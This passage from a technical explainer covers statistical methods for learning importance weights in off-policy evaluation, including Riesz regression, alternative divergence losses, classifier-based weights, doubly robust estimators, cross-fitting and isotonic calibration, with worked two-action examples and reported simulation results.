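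Balance is exact only without a penalty on the coefficients. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the loss, changes the solution to (*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹*h*. With an indicator for each action and λ = 0.1, the weight on B falls from 4 to 2.67, so the weighted average of B's indicator is 0.53 instead of 0.8. Kato (2026) notes in *Riesz Representer Fitting under Bregman Divergence* that balance also fails under cross-fitting, in which analysts fit the weights on one part of the data and use them on another.

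The unpenalised solution has the smallest sum of squares of all weights that balance the features exactly, so if the features include a constant, it also has the largest effective sample size. It is therefore related to "stable balancing weights" in causal inference, which are the least variable weights that achieve balance. Kato describes the two as dual forms of one problem. Hines and Miles point out that several balancing methods calculate weights only for the logged items, instead of learning a function. These methods give no weights for held-out items, so they can't be cross-validated.

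### The data and the fitting procedure

An analyst can learn the weights using only the logged contexts and actions, and actions sampled from the target policy in those contexts. This works for language models even if the interface hides the token probabilities of both models.

Logs that mix several unrecorded policies need no special treatment. In the earlier example of a log from two policies, B makes up 40% of the items. The Riesz loss is lowest at the correct pooled weight for B, 0.8/0.4 = 2, even if the analyst doesn't know which policy took which action. The method still depends on unconfoundedness, because it only matches the recorded contexts and actions.

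Hines and Miles call the step of creating target-policy samples data augmentation. This step also makes the loss easier to use with gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees and works most easily when each row of data requires one prediction. Without augmentation, the loss for one logged item depends on *g* at the logged action and at other actions that the target policy might take. *RieszBoost* solves this by giving the target actions their own rows. A typical procedure for a policy value is as follows.

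1. Divide the logged contexts into a training part and a validation part.
2. In each part, draw one or more target-policy actions for every context. Add these context–action pairs as new rows, marked "target", alongside the rows marked "logged". If there are only a few possible actions, include all of them, weighted by their target probabilities.
3. Choose a model for *g*, and fit it by minimising the average of *g*² over the logged rows minus twice the average of *g* over the target rows, plus any penalty.
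4. Stop training when the loss on the validation part stops improving.
5. Compute *g* for the logged items, multiply each outcome by its weight, and take the average.

Early stopping or a penalty is important with a flexible model, which can otherwise reduce the training loss without limit by making *g* ever larger at target rows unlike any logged row.

Drawing more target actions reduces only one source of noise, often the smaller one. With 1,000 contexts and one draw for each, the share of B has a standard deviation of 0.013 in both the target rows and the log. That is 1.6% of its true value of 0.8 in the target rows, but 6.3% of its true value of 0.2 in the log. The learned weight is the target share divided by the log share, so a thousand more draws from the target policy would hardly improve it.

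### Two routes to the same loss

Computer scientists and econometricians developed this method separately. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, studied predictive models under context shift. They derived the same loss, multiplied by one half, and called the method least-squares importance fitting.

Their weight function is a sum of bell-shaped curves (Gaussian kernels), usually at most 100, with non-negative coefficients. They centre the curves on randomly chosen target points. This puts more curves where target points are common and logged points are rare, which is where the weight is largest and the sum needs the most curves. A penalty sets many of the coefficients to zero. They also found a fast way to trace how the solution changes with the penalty, but it accumulated numerical errors.

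Kanamori and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation that drops the constraint on the coefficients, solves the ridge formula above, and then sets any negative coefficients to zero. It has an exact formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each point in turn serves as test data, so the analyst can quickly choose the width of the curves and the strength of the penalty. In their experiments, the approximation was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster to compute.

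In one of their illustrations, 200 logged points come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 1,000 target points come from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Curves of width 0.1 made the estimated weight too peaked, and curves of width 1 made it too flat. Cross-validation chose a width of 0.3 for the approximate method. The true weight reaches its maximum of about 29 at 2.33, and a log of 200 points contains on average less than one point above 2.33, so the fitted height of the peak depends heavily on the chosen width and penalty.

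*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) combines this loss with neural networks. It still requires nonnegative weights, and it adds calibration constraints and control of the weights' mean square.

The econometricians wanted to correct the bias that machine-learning predictions introduce into estimates of causal effects, which requires a Riesz representer. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Causal and Structural Effects* (2018) learned it with the Lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, and with the related Dantzig selector. Newey and colleagues turned the problem into minimising a loss so that they could use neural networks and other models. They describe the method as "automatic" because it needs no formula for the weight, and a later version of their paper calls it Riesz regression.

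Newey and colleagues also bound the mean squared error of the learned function. The first part of the bound grows with the complexity of the model family, the second depends on how closely the best function in the family matches the true weight, and the third accounts for chance and shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For neural networks, the second part falls more slowly when the input has more dimensions, unless the true weight is correspondingly smoother. The analysis assumes that the difference between the candidate and true functions is bounded, which is demanding when the weights can be very large.

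Bruns-Smith calls the approach of Kanamori and colleagues identical to Riesz regression. Kato (2025), in *Direct Debiased Machine Learning via Bregman Divergence Minimization*, specifies that when the squared loss is used, the two coincide in several applications, including correction for context shift. Kato adds that Riesz regression also covers quantities whose representer can be negative, such as the difference in average outcome between two treatments, while density-ratio methods offer a wider choice of loss functions. Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning*, extended Riesz regression to economic models in which an explanatory variable is related to unobserved causes of the outcome. They show that the data determine the representer if and only if it is the unique optimum of a quadratic objective.

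Bruns-Smith also compares the Riesz loss with a different objective, which Chen, Liao and Sun published in 2014. It maximises

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]}.$$

Multiplying *g* by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the analyst has to set the scale afterwards. In the two-action example, the candidate (1, 16) has the right proportions but is four times too large. Its Riesz loss is 26, far worse than the −3.25 of the true weights, but both have a ratio of 3.25. A candidate's ratio equals the lowest Riesz loss it could reach after rescaling, with the sign reversed.

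The two objectives give numerically identical weights for linear models and for certain more flexible models built from fixed features or kernels, as long as there is no penalty or a ridge penalty. Bruns-Smith shows that the weights can differ under a Lasso penalty or with general machine-learning models such as neural networks. He conjectures that the ratio might then give more accurate weights, though the computation would be harder, and he leaves the statistical analysis to future work.

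### Other losses for the same weight

Squared error is only one way to measure the distance between a candidate and the true weight. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, brought several methods for density ratios into one framework, and Hines and Miles and Kato extended it to Riesz representers. The analyst chooses a strictly convex function *F*, and the error is the gap between *F* at the true weight and the tangent line drawn at the candidate:

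$$F(w)-F(g)-F'(g)(w-g).$$

This gap is called a Bregman divergence. It is zero when *g* = *w* and positive otherwise. The unknown weight drops out of its average in the same way as before. The term *F*(*w*) does not depend on *g*, and the reweighting identity turns the average of *w* × *F*′(*g*) over the logs into the average of *F*′(*g*) under the target policy. That leaves

$$R_F(g)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[F'(g)\,g-F(g)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F'(g)\big].$$

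Choosing *F*(*t*) = *t*²/2 gives half the Riesz loss. Hines and Miles study that choice and three others. The table shows what each one minimises and how its penalty for a small error of fixed size varies with the true weight *t*.

| Loss | Quantity to minimise | Penalty factor | At *t* = 0.25 | At *t* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
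| Kullback–Leibler | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log g]$ | 1/*t* | 4 | 0.25 |
| Classification | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log(1+g)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1+1/g)]$ | 1/(*t*(1 + *t*)) | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Itakura–Saito | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log g]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[1/g]$ | 1/*t*² | 16 | 0.0625 |

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the same weights minimise all four losses, which are 0.25 and 4 in the two-action example. Their solutions differ when the model can't get every weight right. The squared loss penalises an error of 0.1 equally at any weight. A 10% error therefore counts 256 times as much at 4 as at 0.25, so the largest weights dominate the fit. The Itakura–Saito loss penalises a 10% error equally at every weight, so an error of 0.1 counts 256 times as much at 0.25 as at 4. The other two losses fall in between.

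Kato's 2026 paper includes another family of losses, based on the power divergence, that ranges from the squared loss to the Kullback–Leibler loss. He cites earlier work by Sugiyama and colleagues for the view that the squared loss is more robust to outliers, while the Kullback–Leibler loss can do well if the model has the right form. Hines and Miles, however, suspect that the squared loss overfits large weights. These views are compatible because they concern different rows of data. A target row where *g* is close to zero adds a very large −log *g* to the Kullback–Leibler loss but almost nothing to the squared loss. A logged row where *g* is large adds *g*² to the squared loss but only *g* to the Kullback–Leibler loss.

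The choice of loss also affects balance. If the weight is the exponential of a weighted sum of features, minimising the Kullback–Leibler loss without a penalty balances those features exactly, and every weight is positive. This corresponds to entropy balancing. In the response-length example, if the lengths were roughly normal, the weight would be about 0.12 instead of −0.6 for a 20-token response, and about 4.5 instead of 3 for a 200-token response. The mean squared weight would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

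All three alternatives to the squared loss require positive weights, which is a problem when the target policy always picks one particular action in each context. Every other action then has a weight of exactly zero. Hines and Miles handle this by splitting the weight into factors. If the target policy treats everyone, untreated patients get zero, and the weight for a treated patient is

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{treated})}\times\frac{p(x)}{p(x\mid\text{treated})}.$$

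The first factor requires only the overall share of treated patients. The analyst can learn the second without drawing new actions, by comparing the contexts of all patients with those of the treated patients.

### Weights from a classifier

The classification loss, which Hines and Miles call the negative binomial loss, allows an analyst to learn weights with ordinary classification software. She combines equal numbers of logged and target rows, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability *p*(*x*, *a*) that a row is a target row. The importance weight is then the odds,

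$$w(x,a)=\frac{p(x,a)}{1-p(x,a)}.$$

With 1,000 logged rows and 1,000 target rows in the two-action example, B appears in 200 logged rows and 800 target rows. A row with B is therefore a target row with probability 0.8, so the odds are 4, which is the weight for B. If the analyst draws ten target actions for each context, B appears in 8,000 target rows and the odds rise to 40, so she must divide by ten to recover the weight.

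Hines and Miles prove that, when *g* is the classifier's odds, the classification loss equals binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, up to a constant factor. The other losses in the table also correspond to classification losses, but they penalize errors in *p* differently. Cross-entropy penalizes an error of a given size equally at *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8. The squared loss for weights has a penalty factor of 1/(1 − *p*)³, which is 64 times as large at *p* = 0.8 as at *p* = 0.2.

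A classifier only partly avoids the instability of division. If the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.98, the weight falls from 99 to 49. This can easily happen when the target policy's actions differ clearly from the logged ones. Logistic regression, the most common simple classifier, also lacks the exact balance described above. It makes the features match only after weighting the logged rows by *p* and the target rows by 1 − *p*.

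### How the losses compare in simulations

Hines and Miles tested these methods on simulated data, where the true weights are known. Each dataset had 20 independent, normally distributed context variables. They trained each method on 2,000 items, used 10,000 more to compute the weighted estimate, and reported the median over 100 datasets. They defined absolute bias as the distance between the estimate with learned weights and the same estimate with the true weights. They also reported the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the learned weights.

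In the first test, the logged treatment was binary, its probability depended nonlinearly on three context variables, and the target policy treated everyone. The true policy value was 1. The learned weights used the factored formula above, without sampled actions. The plug-in methods used the same kinds of model to estimate each person's probability of treatment, then divided by it.

| Method | Neural network: bias | Neural network: RMSE | Boosted trees: bias | Boosted trees: RMSE |
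|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.822 | 0.983 | 0.630 | 0.901 |
| Squared | 0.078 | 0.674 | 0.244 | 0.617 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.045 | 0.599 | 0.188 | 0.585 |
| Classification | 0.039 | 0.592 | 0.121 | 0.539 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.076 | 0.568 |

The Itakura–Saito loss gave the lowest bias for both kinds of model, and the squared loss gave the highest bias of the four direct methods. The approximate least-squares method of Kanamori and colleagues, which uses a sum of kernels, had a bias of 0.269. Boosted trees with the classification loss gave the most accurate weights, with an RMSE of 0.539, but not the most accurate estimate. Their bias was more than three times that of the best neural network.

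The plug-in results are very poor, and division may not be the only reason. Hines and Miles prove that, for the closely related problem of estimating the average treatment effect, minimising the Itakura–Saito loss is equivalent to the plug-in method with cross-entropy if the analyst writes the weight as a formula in the treatment probability. Some of the gap in the first test may therefore come from how the models represented the weight or how they were trained.

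The second test had a continuous treatment, such as a dose, and the target policy increased everyone's dose by 0.1. The middle 95% of the true weights lay between 0.82 and 1.21. The choice of loss made no clear difference. The true value was 0.6, and the neural networks had biases between 0.013 and 0.015, compared with 0.062 to 0.093 for boosted trees. A plug-in method that estimated the two densities with kernels and divided them had the lowest bias, 0.011, but its weights had a higher RMSE than those of the neural networks (0.078 compared with about 0.048).

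That plug-in method did very badly in the third test, which estimated the average outcome if doses were assigned independently of context. Its bias was 0.39, and the RMSE of its weights was so large (16.3) that Hines and Miles left it off their plots. The shift was still fairly mild, with the middle 95% of the true weights between 0.34 and 2.37. The squared loss again did poorly compared with the other three.

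The third test also compared ways of augmenting the data. A target row here pairs one person's context with another person's dose, and the analyst can choose the pairs by sampling with replacement or by shuffling the doses. Shuffling usually gave better results, but its advantage shrank as the number of target rows per logged row rose from one to ten. Creating new pairs throughout training, instead of fixing them at the start, worked best overall, and the method of choosing pairs then made no clear difference. Only the neural networks could create new pairs during training, because they train on small batches.

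Hines and Miles recommend the classification or Itakura–Saito loss when overlap is poor and the model may overfit large weights. For doses assigned independently of context, they recommend creating new target rows during training. This is also easy to do in off-policy evaluation when the target policy can generate fresh actions for each batch, but they did not test it there. Their simulations also do not cover weights as extreme as those of long language-model responses. In the first test, which had the widest range, 97.5% of the true weights were below 2.84.

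## How errors in learned weights reach the value estimate

In Hines and Miles's first simulation, the most accurate learned weights did not give the most accurate estimate of the policy's value. Weight errors affect the estimate only through the outcomes they multiply, so the damage from an error can range from none to severe, depending on the action.

### The error of a weighted estimate

Suppose an analyst has learned a weight function *ĝ* on separate data and uses it in place of the true weight *w*. On average, the weighted estimate equals 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*ĝy*], whereas the policy value is 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*wy*]. The bias is the difference between them,

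$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat g-w)\,q\big],$$

where *q* is the average outcome of an action in its context.

In the two-action example, the earlier ridge penalty of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the denominator of each weight, which is the logging probability. The weight on A shrinks to 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and the weight on B to 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. The estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53. All the error comes from B, because A's outcome is 0.

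If the analyst counts failures instead of successes, the same weights give an estimate of 0.18 when the true value is 0.20, so the error falls from 0.27 to 0.02. But if she adds 100 points to every outcome, the estimate is about 29 points too low, because the shrunken weights average 0.71 instead of 1.

Self-normalising rescales the weights so that they average 1. Dividing the estimate of 0.53 by the average weight of 0.71 gives 0.75, and adding a constant to the outcomes no longer changes the error. An error of 0.05 remains because the penalty reduced the weight on A by 11% and the weight on B by 33%, and dividing both weights by the same number can't correct that difference.

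Hines and Miles give two upper bounds on the error that don't require knowing how the outcomes depend on the actions. One is the largest outcome times the mean absolute error of the weights. The other is the root mean square of the outcomes times the root mean square of the weight errors. In the example, the second bound is 0.267 for successes, almost exactly the actual error. For failures it is 0.53, about 24 times the actual error.

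In their simulations, too, a lower weight error did not always mean a less biased estimate. With the Itakura–Saito loss, boosted trees had a lower mean absolute weight error than neural networks (0.158 compared with 0.207), but the trees' estimate had more than twice the bias.

### Adding an outcome model

An analyst can also estimate the policy value without weights, by fitting a model *q̂* of the outcome and averaging its predictions over the target policy's actions. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) note in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that this estimate usually has low variance, but its bias is hard to quantify because it depends on how well the chosen family of models can represent the truth.

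The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's estimate and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+\hat g(x_i,a_i)\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Statisticians developed it for incomplete data, and Dudík and colleagues later brought it to contextual bandits.

Its bias follows from the reweighting identity. The first part averages to 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*q̂*], which equals 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*w q̂*]. The second part averages to 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*ĝ*(*q* − *q̂*)]. Subtracting the true value, 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*wq*], leaves

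$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat g-w)(q-\hat q)\big].$$

The doubly robust estimator gets its name because its bias is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the average of the weight error times the outcome model error.

Suppose the outcome model in the example predicts 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the weights are the shrunken ones.

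| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken weights only | 0.533 | −0.267 |
| Shrunken weights, self-normalised | 0.750 | −0.050 |
| Outcome model only | 0.740 | −0.060 |
| Doubly robust | 0.776 | −0.024 |

The outcome model alone gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Its prediction is 0.1 too high for A and 0.1 too low for B, so the correction is −0.8 × 0.22 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.67 × 0.1 = 0.036. With the true weights, the correction would have been 0.06 and the estimate exactly 0.8.

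### Sample splitting and the rate condition

The bias formula assumes that the analyst fitted the weights and the outcome model on different items from the ones she averages over. If she uses the same items, a flexible outcome model can memorise their outcomes. Its errors on those items are then zero, so the correction is zero too, no matter how wrong the model is about other items.

Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data. The analyst divides the log into several parts, fits both functions on all parts but one, and calculates the terms of the estimator on the remaining part. She repeats this for each part and averages all the terms (Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues, 2026, *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning*). The sample variance of the terms also gives a confidence interval.

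That interval is valid only if the bias is much smaller than the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bias can't exceed the root mean squared error of the weights times that of the outcome model, so a sufficient condition is

$$\sqrt n\;\lVert\hat g-w\rVert\;\lVert\hat q-q\rVert\to 0.$$

For example, the errors in the weights and the outcome model could both shrink slightly faster than *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>. The error in the weights could also shrink more slowly, provided the error in the outcome model shrinks fast enough to compensate.

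With 10,000 items, *n*<sup>−1/4</sup> is 0.1 and 1/√*n* is 0.01. If both errors are 0.1, their product is at most 0.01. A purely weighted estimate has no second error to multiply by, so a weight error of 0.1 could cause a bias of 0.1. With a million items and a weight error of *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>, the bias could be more than 30 times as large as 1/√*n*, and the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value.

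### When both fits are poor

The bias also equals the average, under the target policy, of the product of the weights' relative error, (*ĝ* − *w*)/*w*, and the outcome model's error. For B in the example, the relative error is −1/3, the model's error is 0.1, and the target probability is 0.8, so their product is −0.027.

This form shows a weakness of double robustness. If the logging policy rarely took an action that the target policy often takes, there is little data for estimating either the action's weight or its outcome. Both estimates are then likely to have large errors, and the action also counts heavily in the average.

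Suppose the outcome model predicts 0 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives a value estimate of 0.4 on its own. With the shrunken weight of 2.67 on B, the doubly robust estimate is 0.67, which is closer to the truth. If the learned weight on B is 10 instead, the estimate is 1.4, which is impossible and farther from the truth than 0.4. When only one action has a prediction error, the correction improves the estimate if the learned weight is between zero and twice the true weight, and makes it worse otherwise. Weights that are too small are therefore safer here than weights that are much too large.

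Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, report an extreme case. They turned labelled datasets into logged decisions by treating each label as an action and giving an outcome of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. For CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 categories, they used 500 training items to estimate the logging policy and fit the outcome model, and another 1,000 to evaluate the target policy. The outcome model alone had a mean squared error of 0.002. The doubly robust estimator, which added plug-in weights from the poorly estimated logging policy, had a mean squared error of 3,824, whereas always guessing 0.5 would have given at most 0.25.

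Waagepetersen and colleagues tested learned weights on a simulation that Kang and Schafer designed in 2007 to be hard for doubly robust estimators. The task is to estimate an average outcome when some people's outcomes are missing, using distorted versions of the variables that determine both the outcome and whether it is missing. Waagepetersen and colleagues used a version in which some people's outcomes were very unlikely to be observed, so the true weights had no upper limit.

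The basic method, which used separate neural networks for the weights and the outcomes, had a mean squared error several orders of magnitude larger than methods whose networks shared some layers. Even for those methods, standard confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely, with up to 2,000 observations for fitting and another 2,000 for the estimate. Refitting the networks on resampled data gave better intervals, but only one method reached the intended 95% coverage, and only at the largest sample size.

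Farajtabar and colleagues choose the outcome model's parameters to minimise the variance of the doubly robust estimate. An ordinary fit gives priority to the actions that are common in the logs, which may matter little to the target policy. With their method, the product formula for the bias still applies when the weights are wrong.

### How weight fitting goes wrong

Without a penalty or early stopping, a flexible model can keep lowering the sample Riesz loss by raising *g* at target rows unlike any logged row. With 1,000 target rows, raising *g* from 1 to 1,001 at one such row lowers the loss by 2, almost as much as replacing constant weights with the true ones does in the two-action example.

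Kato (2025), citing Kiryo and colleagues (2017), notes that the loss can diverge in finite samples when the model is complex, such as a neural network. The paper also cites Kato and Teshima (2021) among later studies of density-ratio methods for neural networks.

The learned weights on logged items can be too high or too low. Inflated weights may spread to similar logged items and make the estimate too high. But if every text in the data is different and the model is completely flexible, the loss is lowest when *g* is zero at every logged row and grows without limit at every target row. A weighted average over the training log would then be zero, and a doubly robust estimate would equal the outcome model's prediction because its correction would have no weight.

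Early stopping on a validation set limits weight growth only if the set contains logged rows in the region where the weights are growing. Without such rows, larger weights also improve the validation score on the target rows in that region.

A penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit, but it shrinks the largest ones most. If the logging policy takes B once in a thousand times, the true weight is 800, but the ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 0.8/0.101 = 7.9. This causes the same kind of bias as clipping, but unlike a fixed clipping limit, the penalty can be lowered as the log grows. In the original example, lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the estimate from 0.53 to 0.76.

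Practitioners usually choose a penalty by comparing losses on a validation set. This selects the weights with the lowest mean squared error, which may not give the lowest bias for a particular outcome. A purely weighted estimate may need a smaller penalty than a doubly robust one, where the outcome model can correct some of the bias from shrinkage.

### Isotonic calibration

An analyst can correct the sizes of the weights after fitting them. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps a model's ranking of the items and uses the logged data to choose new weights. The paper studies treatment effects, where a treated patient's weight is one divided by the probability of treatment.

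1. Use cross-fitting to predict each patient's probability of treatment.
2. Sort the patients by that prediction.
3. Merge neighbouring patients into groups until the share who received treatment never falls from one group to the next.
4. Give each group a weight equal to its size divided by the number of treated patients in it.

Suppose a model predicts treatment probabilities between 0.01 and 0.02 for a group of 50 patients, which gives weights between 50 and 100. If five of them received treatment, the calibrated weight is 50/5 = 10, so the five treated patients together represent all 50.

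This procedure minimises the Riesz loss among all weights that never rise as the predicted probability of treatment rises. Because this restriction is so strong, van der Laan and colleagues use all the data for the calibration step, without cross-fitting. If a group at the bottom of the ranking contains no treated patients, its weight would be infinite, so they replace it with the largest finite weight.

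The same principle can undo the shrinkage in the two-action example. The shrunken weights of 0.22 and 2.67 are in the right order, so minimising the unpenalised loss while keeping that order restores 0.25 and 4. Calibration can't restore a difference that the first model's weights don't reflect. If that model had given A and B the same weight, calibration would set both to 1, and the estimate would be the logged average of 0.2.

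Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the squared calibration error falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>, regardless of the number of patient characteristics. Calibration also makes the rate condition for the doubly robust estimator easier to meet, because the original predictions may be wrong as long as some order-preserving transformation of them approaches the true weights fast enough. The proof assumes the weights have an upper limit.

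The method was tested on data from a 2017 causal-inference competition, which combined real characteristics of infants with simulated outcomes. All four settings had limited overlap, and each had 250 generated datasets of 4,302 observations. The table gives the root mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate and, in brackets, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

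| Weights | Setting 18 | Setting 20 | Setting 22 | Setting 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.18 (25%) | 0.22 (56%) | 0.22 (18%) | 0.25 (53%) |
| Learned with the Riesz loss | 0.19 (14%) | 0.24 (70%) | 0.14 (62%) | 0.22 (81%) |
| Plug-in, Platt scaling | 0.10 (68%) | 0.14 (87%) | 0.14 (32%) | 0.17 (84%) |
| Plug-in, isotonic calibration | 0.072 (95%) | 0.18 (92%) | 0.12 (79%) | 0.22 (92%) |

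Platt scaling is a simpler form of calibration that fits a logistic curve to the predicted probabilities. Isotonic calibration had the lowest bias and the best coverage of these four methods in every setting. But in settings 20 and 24 its estimates varied more than those with Platt scaling, so its overall error was higher than Platt scaling's.

Learning the weights directly was clearly better than dividing by estimated probabilities in setting 22, but not in settings 18 or 20. In setting 18, direct learning had a bias of 0.18 and a standard error of only 0.072, so most of its confidence intervals missed the true value. When overlap was better, direct learning generally performed best.

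The experiment calibrated only plug-in weights. The theory also covers weights learned with the Riesz loss, but the results don't show how much calibration would have improved those weights.

### Why estimated weights can beat known ones

It seems that known probabilities should always give a better estimate than estimated ones. To see why they may not, split the variance of a single weighted outcome into three parts:

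$$\operatorname{Var}(wy)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(v(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\mu}(wq\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\sigma^2\big].$$

Here *v*(*x*) is the target policy's value in context *x*, and σ² is the variance of the outcome for a given context and action. The first part comes from random variation in the contexts, the second from random variation in the logging policy's actions, and the third from noise in the outcomes.

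The two-action example has only one context and no outcome noise, so all of its variance, 2.56, is in the second part. Plug-in weights remove this variance by adjusting to how often each action actually occurred, as in the earlier log with 180 Bs. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder proved in 2003 that weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of the treatment probability can reach the lowest possible large-sample variance for an average treatment effect, while weighting by the true probability generally doesn't.

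The doubly robust estimator with known weights can remove the same part of the variance if its outcome model is accurate. Estimated weights therefore improve on plain importance sampling with known weights, but not necessarily on the best method that uses known weights.

The benefit depends on estimating the weights from the same data as the policy value, as Hanna and colleagues did. In the two-action example, suppose the analyst instead splits 1,000 items in half, learns the weights from one half, and applies them to the other. The chance shortfalls in one half no longer match those in the other, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for known weights on the same 500 items.

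If she swaps the halves and averages the two results, most of the error cancels. When the first half has too many Bs, the weight learned from it is too low for the second half, while the weight learned from the second half is too high for the first. The average estimate is 0.806, with a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.051 for known weights on all 1,000 items. This cancellation relies on many observations of each action. With few observations, the error from estimating the weights can exceed the variance they remove.

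### Experiments with known and estimated weights

The nonparametric weighting method in Zhu's *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) uses the logging probability as a predictor instead of dividing by it. The method multiplies each logged outcome by the target policy's probability for that action, then fits a smooth curve that predicts this product from the logging probability. It sums the curve's values over all available actions in each context and averages the totals. Plain importance sampling is equivalent to assuming the curve is a straight line through zero. A flexible curve can level off where the logging probabilities are small, so a few rare actions have less effect on the estimate.

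Zhu tested it on nine classification datasets. The logging policy chose labels with randomly drawn probabilities, the target policy was a trained classifier, and the value to estimate was the classifier's error rate. He drew 500 logs from each dataset and repeated the process 20 times. In a second test, he multiplied the logging probabilities by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 before giving them to the estimators. The table shows root mean squared errors for four of the datasets, first with the true probabilities and then with the perturbed ones.

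| Dataset | Plain importance sampling | Doubly robust | Nonparametric weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.070 / 0.319 | 0.075 / 0.337 | 0.036 / 0.034 |
| Glass | 0.233 / 0.302 | 0.238 / 0.282 | 0.238 / 0.226 |
| Pen | 0.033 / 0.081 | 0.051 / 0.216 | 0.022 / 0.020 |
| Yeast | 0.139 / 0.230 | 0.140 / 0.470 | 0.098 / 0.089 |

With the true probabilities, nonparametric weighting had a lower error than plain importance sampling on every dataset except Glass. Perturbing the probabilities made the two standard methods much worse but hardly affected Zhu's method. The doubly robust estimator had little protection against the perturbed probabilities because its linear outcome model was poor, with an error of about 0.51 on Letter when used alone.

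The design probably favours Zhu's method. He drew the logging probabilities at random, so they were not systematically related to the outcomes, and a smooth curve loses little information when the probabilities are slightly wrong. Real logging policies usually favour actions that someone expects to do well.

A separate simulation in the paper, with 20 actions and correct probabilities, included such relationships. When the logging policy favoured actions with low rewards, nonparametric weighting had a bias of −0.070, but its total error was much lower than that of plain importance sampling (0.164 compared with 0.492). When the policy favoured actions with high rewards, the errors were 0.040 and 0.045 respectively. Zhu did not include self-normalised importance sampling in either comparison. His method sums predictions over every available action, so it can't evaluate free text in this form.

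Taufiq and colleagues take another approach and weight each item by its outcome alone. Their marginal density ratio is how much likelier an outcome is under the target policy than under the logging policy, which equals the average importance weight among logged items with that outcome:

$$w(y)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(x,a)\mid y\big].$$

Suppose both actions in the two-action example succeed half the time. The action then doesn't affect the outcome, so every marginal weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average. Its variance is 0.25/*n*, compared with 1.375/*n* for importance sampling with the original weights of 0.25 and 4.

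Taufiq and colleagues prove that the marginal estimator never has a higher variance than plain importance sampling if both sets of weights are known. In practice, the analyst first estimates the ordinary weights and then fits a regression that predicts them from the outcome. Any bias in the ordinary weights carries over to the marginal weights, and errors in the regression add to it. The marginal weights also apply to only one outcome, so estimating both clicks and revenue requires learning them twice.

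In the classification experiments, the marginal estimator had the lowest mean squared error on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, its error was 0.0007, compared with 0.002 for the outcome model and 4,117 for importance sampling. On Letter, the errors were 0.0018, 0.089 and 45. All the weighting methods relied on an estimated logging policy, so these results show how the estimators compare when plug-in weights fail, but not when the weights are known. The experiments also left out self-normalisation, which would have kept the mean squared error at or below 1.

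The variance theorem alone can't explain these gains. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the marginal weight on a success is the target policy's success rate divided by the logging policy's. Multiplying the exact weight by the logged success rate gives the policy value without error, so learning the weight is as hard as the original problem. The improvement must therefore come from how the regression handles noisy weights.

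The advantage was much smaller in a test on records of twin births that estimated the effect of being the heavier twin on mortality. With 50 evaluation records, the average error was 0.062 for the marginal estimator and 0.101 for the doubly robust one. With 200 records, both had an error of 0.065. With 3,200, the errors were 0.061 and 0.069, a difference about the size of their standard errors.

### Which information the weights should use

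The marginal estimator works by ignoring differences between items that have the same outcome. Designers of neural networks that learn weights and outcomes together face a similar choice about what to ignore, because these networks often compress the context into a short list of numbers used for both. Some have tried to preserve whatever predicts the weights. Waagepetersen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, this can raise the variance of the doubly robust estimate and can't lower it.

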